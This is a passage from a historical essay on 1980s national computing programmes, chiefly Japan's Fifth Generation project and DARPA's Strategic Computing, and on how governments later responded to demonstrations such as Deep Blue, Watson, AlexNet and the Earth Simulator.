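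The European spending looks more like a continuing trend than a sudden change. European officials had worried about Japanese and American competition for years. The Community's trade in information technology went from a surplus in 1975 to a deficit of about $9 billion in 1983. France had started its first national computer plan in the 1960s, and West Germany spent roughly £1 billion on successive programmes between 1967 and 1979.

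MITI's memory-chip project of the 1970s produced goods that took sales from American firms, yet it did not prompt as much imitation as the Fifth Generation project, which had no product. Some commentators did see the American military chip programme as a reply to the memory-chip project. The Fifth Generation project, however, had an international launch attended by government delegations that had to report home, and it came when researchers in several countries were short of money and had proposals ready.

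### Whether the West misread Japan

Garvey argues that foreign governments reacted to a threat that did not exist. The Fifth Generation project was the first of Japan's many postwar national computing projects to concentrate on basic research, and it had no plans for commercial products. Its planners were thinking about Japanese society in the 1990s, and one of their main goals was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. A later article by Garvey in the *Pacific Historical Review* develops the argument and relates the project to Japanese ideas about an "information society". Garvey considers the project the first large national programme in artificial intelligence to be free of both military influence and the profit motive.

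This argument is convincing about the short term. A plan for basic research, run by a few dozen people on loan from their employers, was not a bid to dominate the world economy within the decade. The argument is less convincing about why MITI paid for the project. MITI was a trade ministry, the researchers would return to Japan's largest computer companies, and contemporaries could see a commercial side to the project. Gaines reasoned that factories would soon be making more chips than offices and laboratories could use. Only ordinary consumers could absorb the surplus, and they would buy computers only if they could talk to them. On that reading, the planners wanted both a public benefit and a future market. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mistook a long-term hope for a strategy that was already working.

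MITI presented the project as research for the good of mankind, but Keliher reports that many people in the foreign computer industry saw the invitation to foreign academics as a "bare-faced attempt at intellectual exploitation" and a distraction from Japan's barriers to imports.

### Open research in Tokyo, disputes in Washington

ICOT was as open as its founders had said it would be. It published technical reports, many of them in English, held international conferences and welcomed visiting researchers. After a British group visited ICOT, a delegation from its management committee, including managers from NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu, toured Alvey projects in October 1985 (Hansard 1985). Openness also benefited Japan. Treleaven observes that ICOT's committees and conferences gathered information from around the world and passed it quickly to Japanese companies. By contrast, Baker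 had told the British industry briefing in January 1982 that he was "delighted that there are no press".

Officials and scientists in the United States were meanwhile arguing about whether unclassified research should be open to foreigners. In February 1980 the Commerce Department had made the organisers of a computer memory conference withdraw their invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. A year later the presidents of five leading research institutions, including Stanford and MIT, protested against attempts to apply export controls to teaching and to foreign students. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, suggested that scientists in sensitive fields let the government review their papers before publication. That August the Defense Department objected to papers planned for an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew more than a hundred.

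The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared in September 1982. Some panel members had seen secret intelligence, and the panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology. But it found that universities and open scientific exchange caused very little of the damage compared with espionage, illegal sales and legal trade. It recommended protecting the country's lead mainly by doing research faster, which secrecy would hinder.

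The panel accepted limited controls on a small grey area between open and classified work if four conditions all held. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally strict controls.

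President Reagan settled the main question about restricting research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Its policy was that, as far as possible, "the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work rather than informally restrict unclassified papers. The directive covered much of the university research DARPA funded under Strategic Computing, but not the weapons that might result.

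Concern about the Soviet Union lay behind these disputes. The Corson panel based its conditions on Soviet military gains, and the directive opens with Eastern bloc countries' acquisition of American technology. Fear of Japan led more often to commercial secrecy. In June 1982 the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric on charges of trying to buy stolen IBM secrets, and MCC kept its results for the firms that had paid for them. MCC's first head was Inman, who had left the CIA in 1982. Competition with Japan did not become a prominent reason for closing a government scientific meeting until July 1987, when the Reagan administration barred foreign representatives from a conference on the commercial uses of superconductors.

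## What the 1980s computing programmes built, and how reliable it was

Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993, according to accounts DARPA released to Roland and Shiman. DARPA (1983) had complained that existing computers were too rigid to adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". To show what better ones could do, the agency chose an application for each armed service: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a set of planning programs for the navy. The military had paid for most American research on artificial intelligence since the late 1950s, but *Computing, research, and war* points out that it had not tied this research to specific products before.

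The products were supposed to use chips, parallel computers and software that other DARPA contractors were still inventing. The air force had taken the same gamble with the Atlas missile, whose builders had started on the factory and the bases before they had a working design.

### A vehicle that followed the road

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver under a contract worth $10.6 million. It was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with racks of computers inside and a colour video camera on top.

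The software worked in three stages. A vision program combined the camera's red, green and blue images to make the pavement stand out, traced the two edges of the road and calculated a line of points midway between them. A reasoning program compared this line with earlier ones and, if it was plausible, turned it into a path. A control program then steered along the path, using a compass and a distance counter to correct the course. When the vision program produced nothing usable, the reasoning program filled in a stretch of road from stored data.

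In the first public trial, the vision program produced 238 descriptions of the road in 1,060 seconds, or about one every four and a half seconds. The vehicle moved about four metres between descriptions. At 20 km/h it would have moved 25 metres, which is why DARPA was counting on much faster computers. The agency estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million.

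| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of nearly straight road, with up to a quarter of it driven without vision | 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h, 86 percent of it using vision |
| November 1985 | Drive straights at up to 10 km/h and a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and return, all using vision | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
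| June 1986 | Follow the road with a rebuilt vision system | Passed, and repeated for the press a few weeks later |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and steer round plastic bins | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and passed the bins at up to 8 km/h |

Matthew Turk and colleagues, who worked on the vehicle's vision system, reported in *VITS* (1988) that the vehicle had covered up to 4.5 km in public trials, at speeds of up to 10 km/h. They wrote the paper before the results of the last trial were available.

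The engineers achieved these results on a road they knew well. In the two months before the June 1986 trial, they ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole course. The software's performance varied from month to month and even from run to run. It could reliably tell pavement from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. Tree shadows and asphalt patches also caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had similar trouble with a smaller robot in a park. Their software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because the trunks had sharper edges, so the researchers had to mark the real road with masking tape.

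The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-following software, had to replace it repeatedly. Its first program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The next program assumed that the ground was flat, which simplified the geometry but caused errors on hills. For example, if a camera three metres above the ground detects the start of a bend five degrees below the horizontal, the bend is 3 ÷ tan 5°, or about 34 metres, away on flat ground. If the road climbs at two degrees, the bend is only 3 ÷ (tan 5° + tan 2°), or about 25 metres, away, so a vehicle using the flat-ground estimate will turn almost ten metres too late. Maryland's third program could handle uneven ground but failed on curves. A fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. As late as 1991, the Carnegie Mellon researchers concluded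 that no single vision system could deal with every kind of road.

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich used modest computers to drive a van much faster, at up to 96 km/h, on a stretch of autobahn that had not yet opened to traffic. Their software followed a few features of the road from one image to the next instead of analysing each whole scene afresh. An empty motorway is easier to drive on than a patched road in Colorado, but the result suggests that faster computers were not the only way to improve self-driving vehicles.

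### How the trials shaped the research

Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme at DARPA, deliberately set a demanding schedule. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's artificial intelligence research, asked computer vision specialists how fast they could progress. Kelly recalled that he took their numbers and "sort of added twenty percent to them". When they objected, he accepted a slower schedule that they still thought too hard, though he considered it too easy. Ohlander called the programme "a real stretch", much more so than the other two applications.

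DARPA then tightened the schedule further. It added the May 1985 trial six months before the first planned trial, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. It also introduced a yearly preview of the technology for the next trial. But the research meant to supply the vehicle had barely begun. MIT received its contract for parallel vision software in August 1985, three months after the first trial, and three other contractors had to wait until 1986.

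Martin Marietta therefore bought most of its components ready-made and chose software that would pass the next trial. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so it could not be tested in a parking lot. The speed targets also pushed aside research that is best done slowly, such as better ways to separate road from background in an image.

Ohlander had worried from the start that the trials would leave no time for experimental software, so he paid Carnegie Mellon for a separate vehicle. He later recalled a "hankering" to see what a university could do "with a lot less money". Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work there, feared that DARPA would sacrifice the programme's scientific goals to "engineering and demos". In November 1987, the day after the most successful trial of Martin Marietta's vehicle, a panel of officials and researchers visited Denver.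 One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the programme "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort shopping for existing techniques. DARPA abandoned the performance targets, and in April 1988 it cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle. The army had never shown much interest in it, and one officer objected that something so large, slow and white would be an easy target.

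Thorpe and Kanade had their own vehicle to promote, but the contract dates support their complaint, and Ohlander had foreseen the problem. The trials were useful because they exposed faults that laboratory tests had missed, but working to pass the next trial left no time to fix those faults in a general way. Pressure from DARPA's funders explains this rush better than fear of Japan does. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had promised Congress products by set dates, and DARPA used the trials to show that it was keeping his promise.

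### Assistants for pilots and admirals

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems meant to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. According to the Good Science Project, each company was willing to pay half the development costs because it hoped to win the contract for the air force's next fighter.

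In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, which was six times too slow. The developers had expected this and were waiting for faster computers. A second demonstration, in November 1989, included less perfect sensor data. The air force then asked for a version that could keep up with combat and handle its uncertainty, but the project ended around 1991 without producing one.

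The navy got the most useful results. Its main program, FRESH, kept track of which ships in the Pacific were ready for service and helped assign them. DARPA installed it in 1986 next to the fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where it received the same data as the staff but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the navy was using FRESH routinely, and work that took the staff fifteen hours took the program ninety minutes.

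Daily use by the people who needed the program was a better test of reliability than a public trial, because they could check its answers. Its task was also easier because ships report their condition in a standard form, so the program didn't have to interpret a video image and decide whether a dark patch was a shadow.

A second naval program, which assessed threats to a group of warships, went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The navy found the program promising, although it could not keep up with events. Secrecy made it harder to improve, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers who wrote it had no security clearance. They developed it with false data, and the navy removed the real data before sending the program back to them each time.

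### The case against relying on such systems in war

The strongest criticism of Strategic Computing came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1981. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, made their case in 1984 and 1985. In an article reprinted by Computers and People (1985), they objected to the plan to let computers take part in critical military decisions. They did not oppose military projects in general or doubt that artificial intelligence was important.

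DARPA reasoned that commanders had to rely more on computers because weapons were getting faster. It also argued that battles were becoming too unpredictable for existing computers to handle. Since people could not cope without computers either, DARPA proposed to build more capable ones. In its plan, it applied this argument even to defence against nuclear missiles, where it foresaw "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

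Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that every computer system responds properly only to a limited range of situations. American missile-warning systems had repeatedly given false alarms, for reasons that included a rising moon, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded by mistake. In one of these alarms, at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were approaching (Borning, 1987). Such alarms had not led to war because people with judgement and common sense had time to recognise them as false.

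A machine that replaced those people would need common sense too. The three critics gave the example of someone directing a friend to a house, who does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres because the friend will know what to do about them. People use such knowledge without noticing it, and nobody can list in advance which parts they will need. Programmers therefore cannot write it all down as rules, and a system without it may react wildly to an event they did not foresee. DARPA itself had stressed that war is full of such events. The critics concluded that the agency was hoping for reliable decisions in circumstances where perhaps neither computers nor people could make them.

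*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on a University of Edinburgh website, extends the argument to Europe, where medium-range missiles had cut the warning time to eight minutes. It also applies the argument to civilian uses such as nuclear power stations and driverless trains.

### The replies

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, defended automated decisions poorly at a Senate hearing on missile defence in April 1984. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper answered that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake", and Biden replied that he was now convinced Cooper should not be running the programme. The critics quoted the exchange as proof of unrealistic faith in computers. But Cooper privately opposed the policy he was defending, because he did not think missile defence would work.

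Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at the Xerox centre where the critics' group had begun, offered a better defence. In *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, Stefik (1985) found the programme ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps overscheduled and poorly defined in places. The critics had asked whether anyone should trust the finished machines in a crisis, whereas Stefik was assessing a research programme, which can be worth paying for even if its products are never fit for that use. Jonathan Jacky, who criticised the programme in a 1987 book chapter, accuses the Defense Department's advocates of bluster and the computer scientists who supported them of evasion in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

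In 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the three applications and suggested more, but two members of its panel dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan overemphasised "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". Robert Everett, who had helped design the country's first computerised air defence system, said the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers.

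The results supported much of what the critics had said about unforeseen conditions. DARPA's contractors also failed to build the general expert system that the agency had hoped to use in many fields. But the programme never put a computer in charge of nuclear weapons, and its most successful application gave advice to officers who had time to reject it.

David Parnas made a related argument about missile defence. *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) gives his reasons for resigning that year from a government panel on the computing it would need. The software would have to recognise targets whose behaviour nobody could know beforehand. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and a battle would be over before they could correct a fault. Large programs normally become dependable only after people have used them and fixed what went wrong, so Parnas concluded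 that nobody could justifiably trust this one. The panel, later known as the Eastport group, concluded in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the system was split into parts that could work independently. Missile defence shared some technology with Strategic Computing but began differently, with a speech by President Reagan in March 1983, when no rival had demonstrated such a system.

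### What Alvey did about software

Britain's Alvey programme is evidence that a research programme prompted by a rival's announcement can still give attention to reliability. The committee that designed it proposed spending £70 million, a fifth of the total, on software engineering. This covered better ways to write large programs, ways to measure their reliability, and formal methods, in which engineers state mathematically what a program must do and then prove that it does it. Much of the money was meant to make programmers more productive, so the committee intended at most £70 million for reliability.

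Proving that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is complete. Suppose an engineer specifies that a program must print a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that prints nothing meets this requirement, since no two names are out of order. The engineer must also specify that each name appears exactly as often as in the original list. Formal methods can remove many faults, but an engineer cannot use them to discover that a missile-warning system needs a rule about the moon. They were therefore only a partial answer to Ornstein, Smith and Suchman.

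Alvey paid for large sets of programming tools, which few companies adopted, and for research at City University in London on how to predict a program's failure rate from its record in testing. If testers run a program for 1,000 hours without a failure, they have good evidence that it will run for another ten hours, but almost none that it will run for 100,000, the sort of figure an aircraft safety system needs. Such research set limits on what anyone could responsibly claim for software. Strategic Computing's showcase projects had no real equivalent.

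The government asked researchers at the universities of Sussex and Manchester to evaluate the Alvey programme. Their final report, *Evaluation of the Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (Guy, Georghiou and colleagues, 1991), concluded that the programme had met many of its technical aims and brought companies and universities together, but had not made the British IT industry more competitive. By then the government had turned down a proposed successor costing about £1 billion.

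The attention to software had more to do with existing British expertise than with Japan. British universities were already strong in the mathematics of programming, and the Ministry of Defence had its own specialists in checking software. In 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard that called for formal methods in safety-critical military software. Alvey had trained some of the people who could apply the standard, but the ministry was interested in formal methods before Alvey began.

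The European Community's ESPRIT programme also supported formal methods, among other things. It produced a parallel computer, Supernode, built from British chips, and a shared standard for connecting programming tools. Treleaven thinks that the Japanese project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. European companies and universities had previously had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. By the early 1990s, University College London was working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven also noted, perhaps as a drawback, that the joint research was becoming steadily more applied.

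### What Japan had built by 1992

At a final conference in Tokyo in June 1992, the institute that ran the Fifth Generation project (ICOT) showed a family of parallel computers designed for logic programming. Five companies had built different versions, the largest with 512 processors. The fastest could make roughly a hundred million logical inferences a second, thousands of times more than the project's first machine but short of the billion the planners had mentioned. ICOT had also written an operating system and programs for legal reasoning, circuit design and comparing proteins. One of its programs, a theorem prover, settled several open questions in algebra.

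The Fifth Generation project had not built a computer that could hold a conversation or interpret pictures as people do. The *New York Times* headlined its report on the conference "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Edward Feigenbaum, whose book had done much to spread alarm about the project, led an American panel that studied it in 1992. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Japan* (1993), the panel praised the parallel computers and said the project had brought Japanese researchers up to the state of the art. But it found that ICOT had done little to advance artificial intelligence itself and had dropped its work on ordinary language or passed it to others.

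Treleaven's evaluation from the same period was more generous. He counted the original plan among the project's achievements, since it had given researchers elsewhere a "Road Map". His own university had benefited from the European programmes that followed. He judged the project largely by its influence, whereas Feigenbaum's panel judged it by its results. There was little sign in either account of the industrial domination that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted.

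The Japanese machines lost to ordinary processors mainly because the performance of standard microprocessors grew by about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s. At that rate, a special machine that starts ten times faster than an ordinary one loses its lead in under six years, and building it may take three or four of those years. The makers of ordinary chips could also spread the cost of each new design over millions of sales, while ICOT's partners were building a handful of machines for researchers. Programmers also found ways to run logic programs efficiently on standard computers, so customers had little reason to buy a special one.

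ICOT's programming language, KL1, made matters worse. In ordinary logic programming, a computer that follows one rule to a dead end goes back and tries another. This is awkward with hundreds of processors, because each must keep track of the others' abandoned attempts. KL1 avoided the problem by committing to a rule as soon as its opening conditions held and discarding the alternatives. That made parallel machines easier to build, but programmers had to write the search for alternatives themselves, losing the automatic search that had been one of the main attractions of logic programming.

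American researchers made a similar mistake. DARPA bought them special computers for Lisp, the language most of them used for artificial intelligence, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. Buyers in both Japan and the United States had assumed that intelligent programs would need special hardware.

### The cuts, and what outlasted them

Strategic Computing lost funding long before anyone could judge its results. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that required automatic cuts in federal spending. He exempted missile defence, so other military research took larger cuts. DARPA had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986 but ended up with $104 million to spend. Carnegie Mellon had proposed up to five vehicles but got only one.

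Stephen Squires, who managed the research on parallel computers, protected work on prototype hardware, cutting it by less than 4 percent. He cut the rest of his programme, which included general software, programming tools and performance modelling, by 86 percent. This is the clearest case of underinvestment in Strategic Computing, but he was responding to a shrinking budget, three years after the alarm about Japan. The resulting machines were fast but very hard to program.

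Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that money could advance artificial intelligence until someone had better ideas, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. His office's spending on artificial intelligence and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He made an exception for speech recognition, partly because its researchers were developing standard tests. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised a vocabulary of 1,000 words with more than 90 percent accuracy, whoever was speaking. Research groups could run their programs on the same recorded sentences and compare error rates, which were a much better measure of reliability than a vehicle's success on a familiar road. Speech recognition was one of the few fields that met the targets set in 1983.

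Parallel computing began as a means to machine intelligence but became the main goal. In the early 1990s DARPA moved its remaining effort into a wider federal programme for high-performance computing, intended mostly for scientific calculation. In late 1996 Intel, whose parallel machines DARPA had supported, built the first computer to exceed a trillion calculations a second. Thinking Machines, which had relied heavily on DARPA, stopped making computers and turned to software. Roland and Shiman complain that DARPA quietly abandoned its promise of intelligent machines and that Congress never asked it to account for this, although congressional auditors noticed the change in 1993. *Computer technology*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that the goals kept shifting but considers it misleading to call the programme a failure.

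The best argument for that view is a logistics program called DART, which helped the armed forces plan the movement of troops and equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report, as hearsay, a claim that its value repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on artificial intelligence. Even if that is exaggerated, DART was a success like the navy's FRESH. Both programs did a well-defined planning job for people who could check their work.

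Carnegie Mellon also kept improving its self-driving vehicle after DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's, and a later model reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. That model used neural networks, which learn from examples and which Strategic Computing had largely passed over. The programme had, however, increased the number of people who could do such work. By the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had helped 120 students earn master's degrees in computer science and 100 earn doctorates.

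## Computing demonstrations that changed policy little or only narrowly, 1997 to 2012

Large government programmes followed both Sputnik and the Fifth Generation announcement, so these two cases cannot show how often a demonstration has that effect. Suppose machines astonish the public ten times, and new programmes follow in three of those cases. Someone who studies only those three will overestimate the effect of such events. That person may also see that researchers had a proposal ready in all three cases and credit the proposals, without knowing that researchers had proposals ready in the other seven too.

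Four computing demonstrations between 1997 and 2012 help to correct this bias. Deep Blue, Watson and AlexNet impressed people but led to little or no known change in government plans. But Japan's Earth Simulator prompted a narrow American response.

### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. IBM had hired two of its designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, in 1989, after their earlier program became the first to defeat a grandmaster, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Deep Blue used chips made only for chess and examined up to 200 million positions a second. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the result a big surprise to most spectators. The press presented the match as a contest between people and machines, and *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the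 words "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM gained most from the match, and EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* credits the publicity with adding billions of dollars to the company's value.

No government appears to have changed its research plans because of the match. The United States did change its plans for computing research around that time, but for other reasons. In 1997 the National Science Foundation reorganised its supercomputer centres, following a 1995 task force report. In February 1999 a presidential committee complained that federal computing research concentrated too much on near-term problems, and the foundation started a new programme in response. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) describes both changes without mentioning chess. American officials had proposals and the power to adopt them, but an American company's victory gave them no foreign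 rival to cite. To Russians, Deep Blue was a foreign machine that had beaten their champion, but there is no sign of a Russian programme either. The Russian government was short of money and defaulted on its debts in 1998.

In February 2011 IBM's next famous machine, Watson, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Jennings had once won 74 games in a row, and Rutter was the show's biggest money winner. Two weeks later IBM took Watson to Capitol Hill to play five members of Congress, as PBS's *Congressman vs. the Machine* (2011) reported. Representative Rush Holt, a nuclear physicist and former *Jeopardy!* champion, beat it $8,600 to $6,200. Holt said in a statement quoted by The Daily Princetonian (2011) that he was proud to help highlight the importance of research and of science and mathematics education.

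No new American programme seems to have followed from IBM's visit, even though legislators saw the demonstration up close and President Obama had called for more research spending in his "Sputnik moment" speech weeks earlier. The visit was not tied to any bill that legislators could support.

South Korea may have responded to Watson with Exobrain, a ten-year project to answer questions in Korean. The state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and its partners began the project in May 2013, 27 months after Watson's quiz. Exobrain won a quiz against human champions in November 2016, and ETRI (2016) compared Exobrain's average score of 83 percent with the 70 percent that ETRI attributed to Watson in 2011. When the project ended, ETRI (2023) said it had helped keep Google and IBM from taking over the Korean market.

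These statements prove that ETRI later measured itself against Watson, but not that Watson led the government to start the project. Exobrain began three months too late to count under a two-year limit, but a project of that size takes time to plan, so the government may have decided on it within the limit. A planning document from 2011 or 2012 would settle the question.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards sold for computer games. In a 2012 image-recognition contest, programs had five guesses to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for about 15 percent of the photographs, compared with about 26 percent for the best rival team.

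The contest organisers presented the results at a specialist workshop in Florence, and no well-known champion had lost. Companies recognised the result's importance before the public did, and Google bought the three researchers' new firm in March 2013.

It is uncertain whether AlexNet had led any government to change its plans by the autumn of 2014. An agency can move money towards a promising method by approving different grant applications, without a speech or a new programme. AlexNet is therefore a less certain example than Deep Blue of a demonstration that governments did not respond to, although it mattered far more to later research.

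### The Earth Simulator and the size of its lead

The Earth Simulator, a supercomputer in Yokohama, began running in March 2002. The Japanese company NEC had built it for the government, at a cost of $350 million to $400 million, to model climate, weather and earthquakes. On a standard test, it made 35.6 trillion calculations a second. The previous record holder, an IBM machine called ASCI White at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, made about 7 trillion.

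Jack Dongarra, who helped compile the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, told the *New York Times*, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands." Not everyone was alarmed. Farber (2002), in *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. Falls Back*, forwarded the article to a mailing list, commenting that networks of smaller computers might eventually make such machines "dinosaurs".

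The size of the lead depended on the comparison. In *The Challenge and Promise of Scientific Computing*, the U.S. Department of Energy wrote that the machine's theoretical top speed was three times that of any American computer. On the standard test, it was five times as fast as ASCI White. *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, the department's budget request for 2005, put the lead over the best American machine for civilian science at about fifty times.

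The larger figure had a basis in the machines' design. American manufacturers had mostly turned to linking thousands of ordinary chips. In a weather model, each part of the atmosphere affects the parts around it, so the chips must keep exchanging results and spend much of their time waiting. NEC used specialised processors with faster connections. The House Committee on Science's *Supercomputing* (2003), the record of a hearing that July, reports that typical scientific programs used 5 to 10 percent of an American supercomputer's theoretical speed, but 30 to 50 percent of the Earth Simulator's.

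The Energy Department's main civilian machine had a theoretical speed of 5 trillion calculations a second. At 10 percent efficiency it would run at 0.5 trillion, one fiftieth of the 25 trillion the department said the Earth Simulator could sustain. This is probably how the department got its figure. The comparison left out the faster machines at the weapons laboratories, and the department added this qualification in its request for 2006.

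In 1996 American climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research had tried to buy a supercomputer of this type from NEC, but Congress blocked the purchase. American trade policy therefore partly caused the difference in speed.

### Hearings and studies

The alarm led to several studies. The Energy Department asked the National Research Council to assess American supercomputing, and the Senate then asked for an evaluation of the weapons laboratories' computing programme too, according to the National Academies. The White House set up a task force to plan future spending. At the July 2003 hearing, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called for better coordination between agencies but denied that the country had reached "a point of crisis". He pointed out that Americans still built and used most supercomputers.

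Some of the proposals predated the alarm over the Earth Simulator. In 2000 a Pentagon advisory board recommended continued support for the American manufacturer Cray. Congress ordered a long-term defence plan for supercomputing in its budget for fiscal year 2002, before the Earth Simulator was running. The plan, published in 2003, recommended spending $390 million a year.

The National Research Council called the Earth Simulator a "wake-up call" but did not think a faster foreign computer necessarily endangered American security. Its committee believed the United States could have built an equally capable machine for a similar amount. It was more worried that the Earth Simulator might be the last of its kind, because two of the three Japanese companies that made processors of that type had stopped and the Japanese government seemed less willing to subsidise them. The committee advised spending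 about $140 million a year on demonstration projects and wanted fewer barriers to working with foreign researchers.

The United States regained first place in November 2004 with IBM's Blue Gene/L, one of two machines in a $290 million contract that the Energy Department announced in November 2002 (CBS News, 2002). After the award, the computer designer Gordon Bell offered to bet $1,000 that IBM could not match the cost performance of Japan's Earth Simulator within a year, according to MIT Technology Review. IBM had started the Blue Gene project in 1999, so the Earth Simulator can at most have made the project more urgent.

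### What Congress authorised and what it provided

In May 2004 the Energy Department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to lead the building of a computer that would surpass the Earth Simulator. The first payment was $25 million, according to the laboratory's *Department of Energy Awards $25 Million to Oak Ridge National Lab* (2004). Nextgov's *Oak Ridge gets super win* (2004) put the expected cost at $150 million to $200 million over five years.

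Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act that November. Its sponsor, Representative Judy Biggert, represented the Illinois district that included Argonne National Laboratory, a partner in the Oak Ridge project. The bill as introduced, the *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004), named the Japanese machine and concluded that the United States "no longer has a clear lead". In a later history, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) described the award as following the Act, but the award came six months earlier.

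The U.S. Congress authorised $50 million for fiscal year 2005, $55 million for 2006 and $60 million for 2007, on top of other money for supercomputing. Mark (2004), in *Congress OKs Funding U.S. Supercomputers*, reported that the bill "dedicates" the $165 million total. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate appropriation. The table compares the amounts the Act authorised with the budget for the Energy Department's scientific computing programme, before small cuts and transfers.

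| Fiscal year | Administration's request ($ millions) | Appropriation | Added by Congress | Authorised by the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 173.5 | 203.5 | 30 | None |
| 2005 | 204.3 | 234.3 | 30 | 50 |
| 2006 | 207.1 | 237.1 | 30 | 55 |

Congress added the same $30 million in the year before the Act as in each of the two years after it, so the Act probably made little difference. The programme got $30 million more than the administration's 2004 request in that year, and about $60 million more than that request in each of the next two. Some of this would have come from ordinary growth. The new money was substantial for the programme, but small compared with the $847 million that federal agencies had requested for supercomputing in 2003.

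The administration was less enthusiastic than Congress. Government Executive's *House seeks more supercomputing funds* (2004) reported that the House Appropriations Committee complained in July 2004 that the White House task force had not led to larger requests. The first request after the Act was about $25 million below what the programme had just received. The department did not seek a large increase until its request for 2007, which was for $319 million. By then President Bush had announced a wider plan to spend more on the physical sciences, and the department had dropped the Earth Simulator from the overview of its request.

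### Four features of the events

Any of four factors could help explain why a country responded to a demonstration: the system had a foreign owner, the event threatened security or national pride, a proposal was ready, or an official was able to act. The explanation can differ between countries watching the same event.

| Event and country responding | Foreign owner | Threat | Ready proposal | Official able to act | Response within two years |
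|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, United States | No | No | Yes, for computing in general | Yes | No sign of one |
| Watson, United States | No | No | None attached to it | Yes | No sign of one |
| Watson, South Korea | Yes | To the home market | Unclear | Yes | Possible, but work began after 27 months |
| AlexNet, United States | Yes, until Google bought the firm | No | Unclear | Unclear | Uncertain |
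| Earth Simulator, United States | Yes | Mainly to pride | Yes | Yes | Studies, a law and some money |

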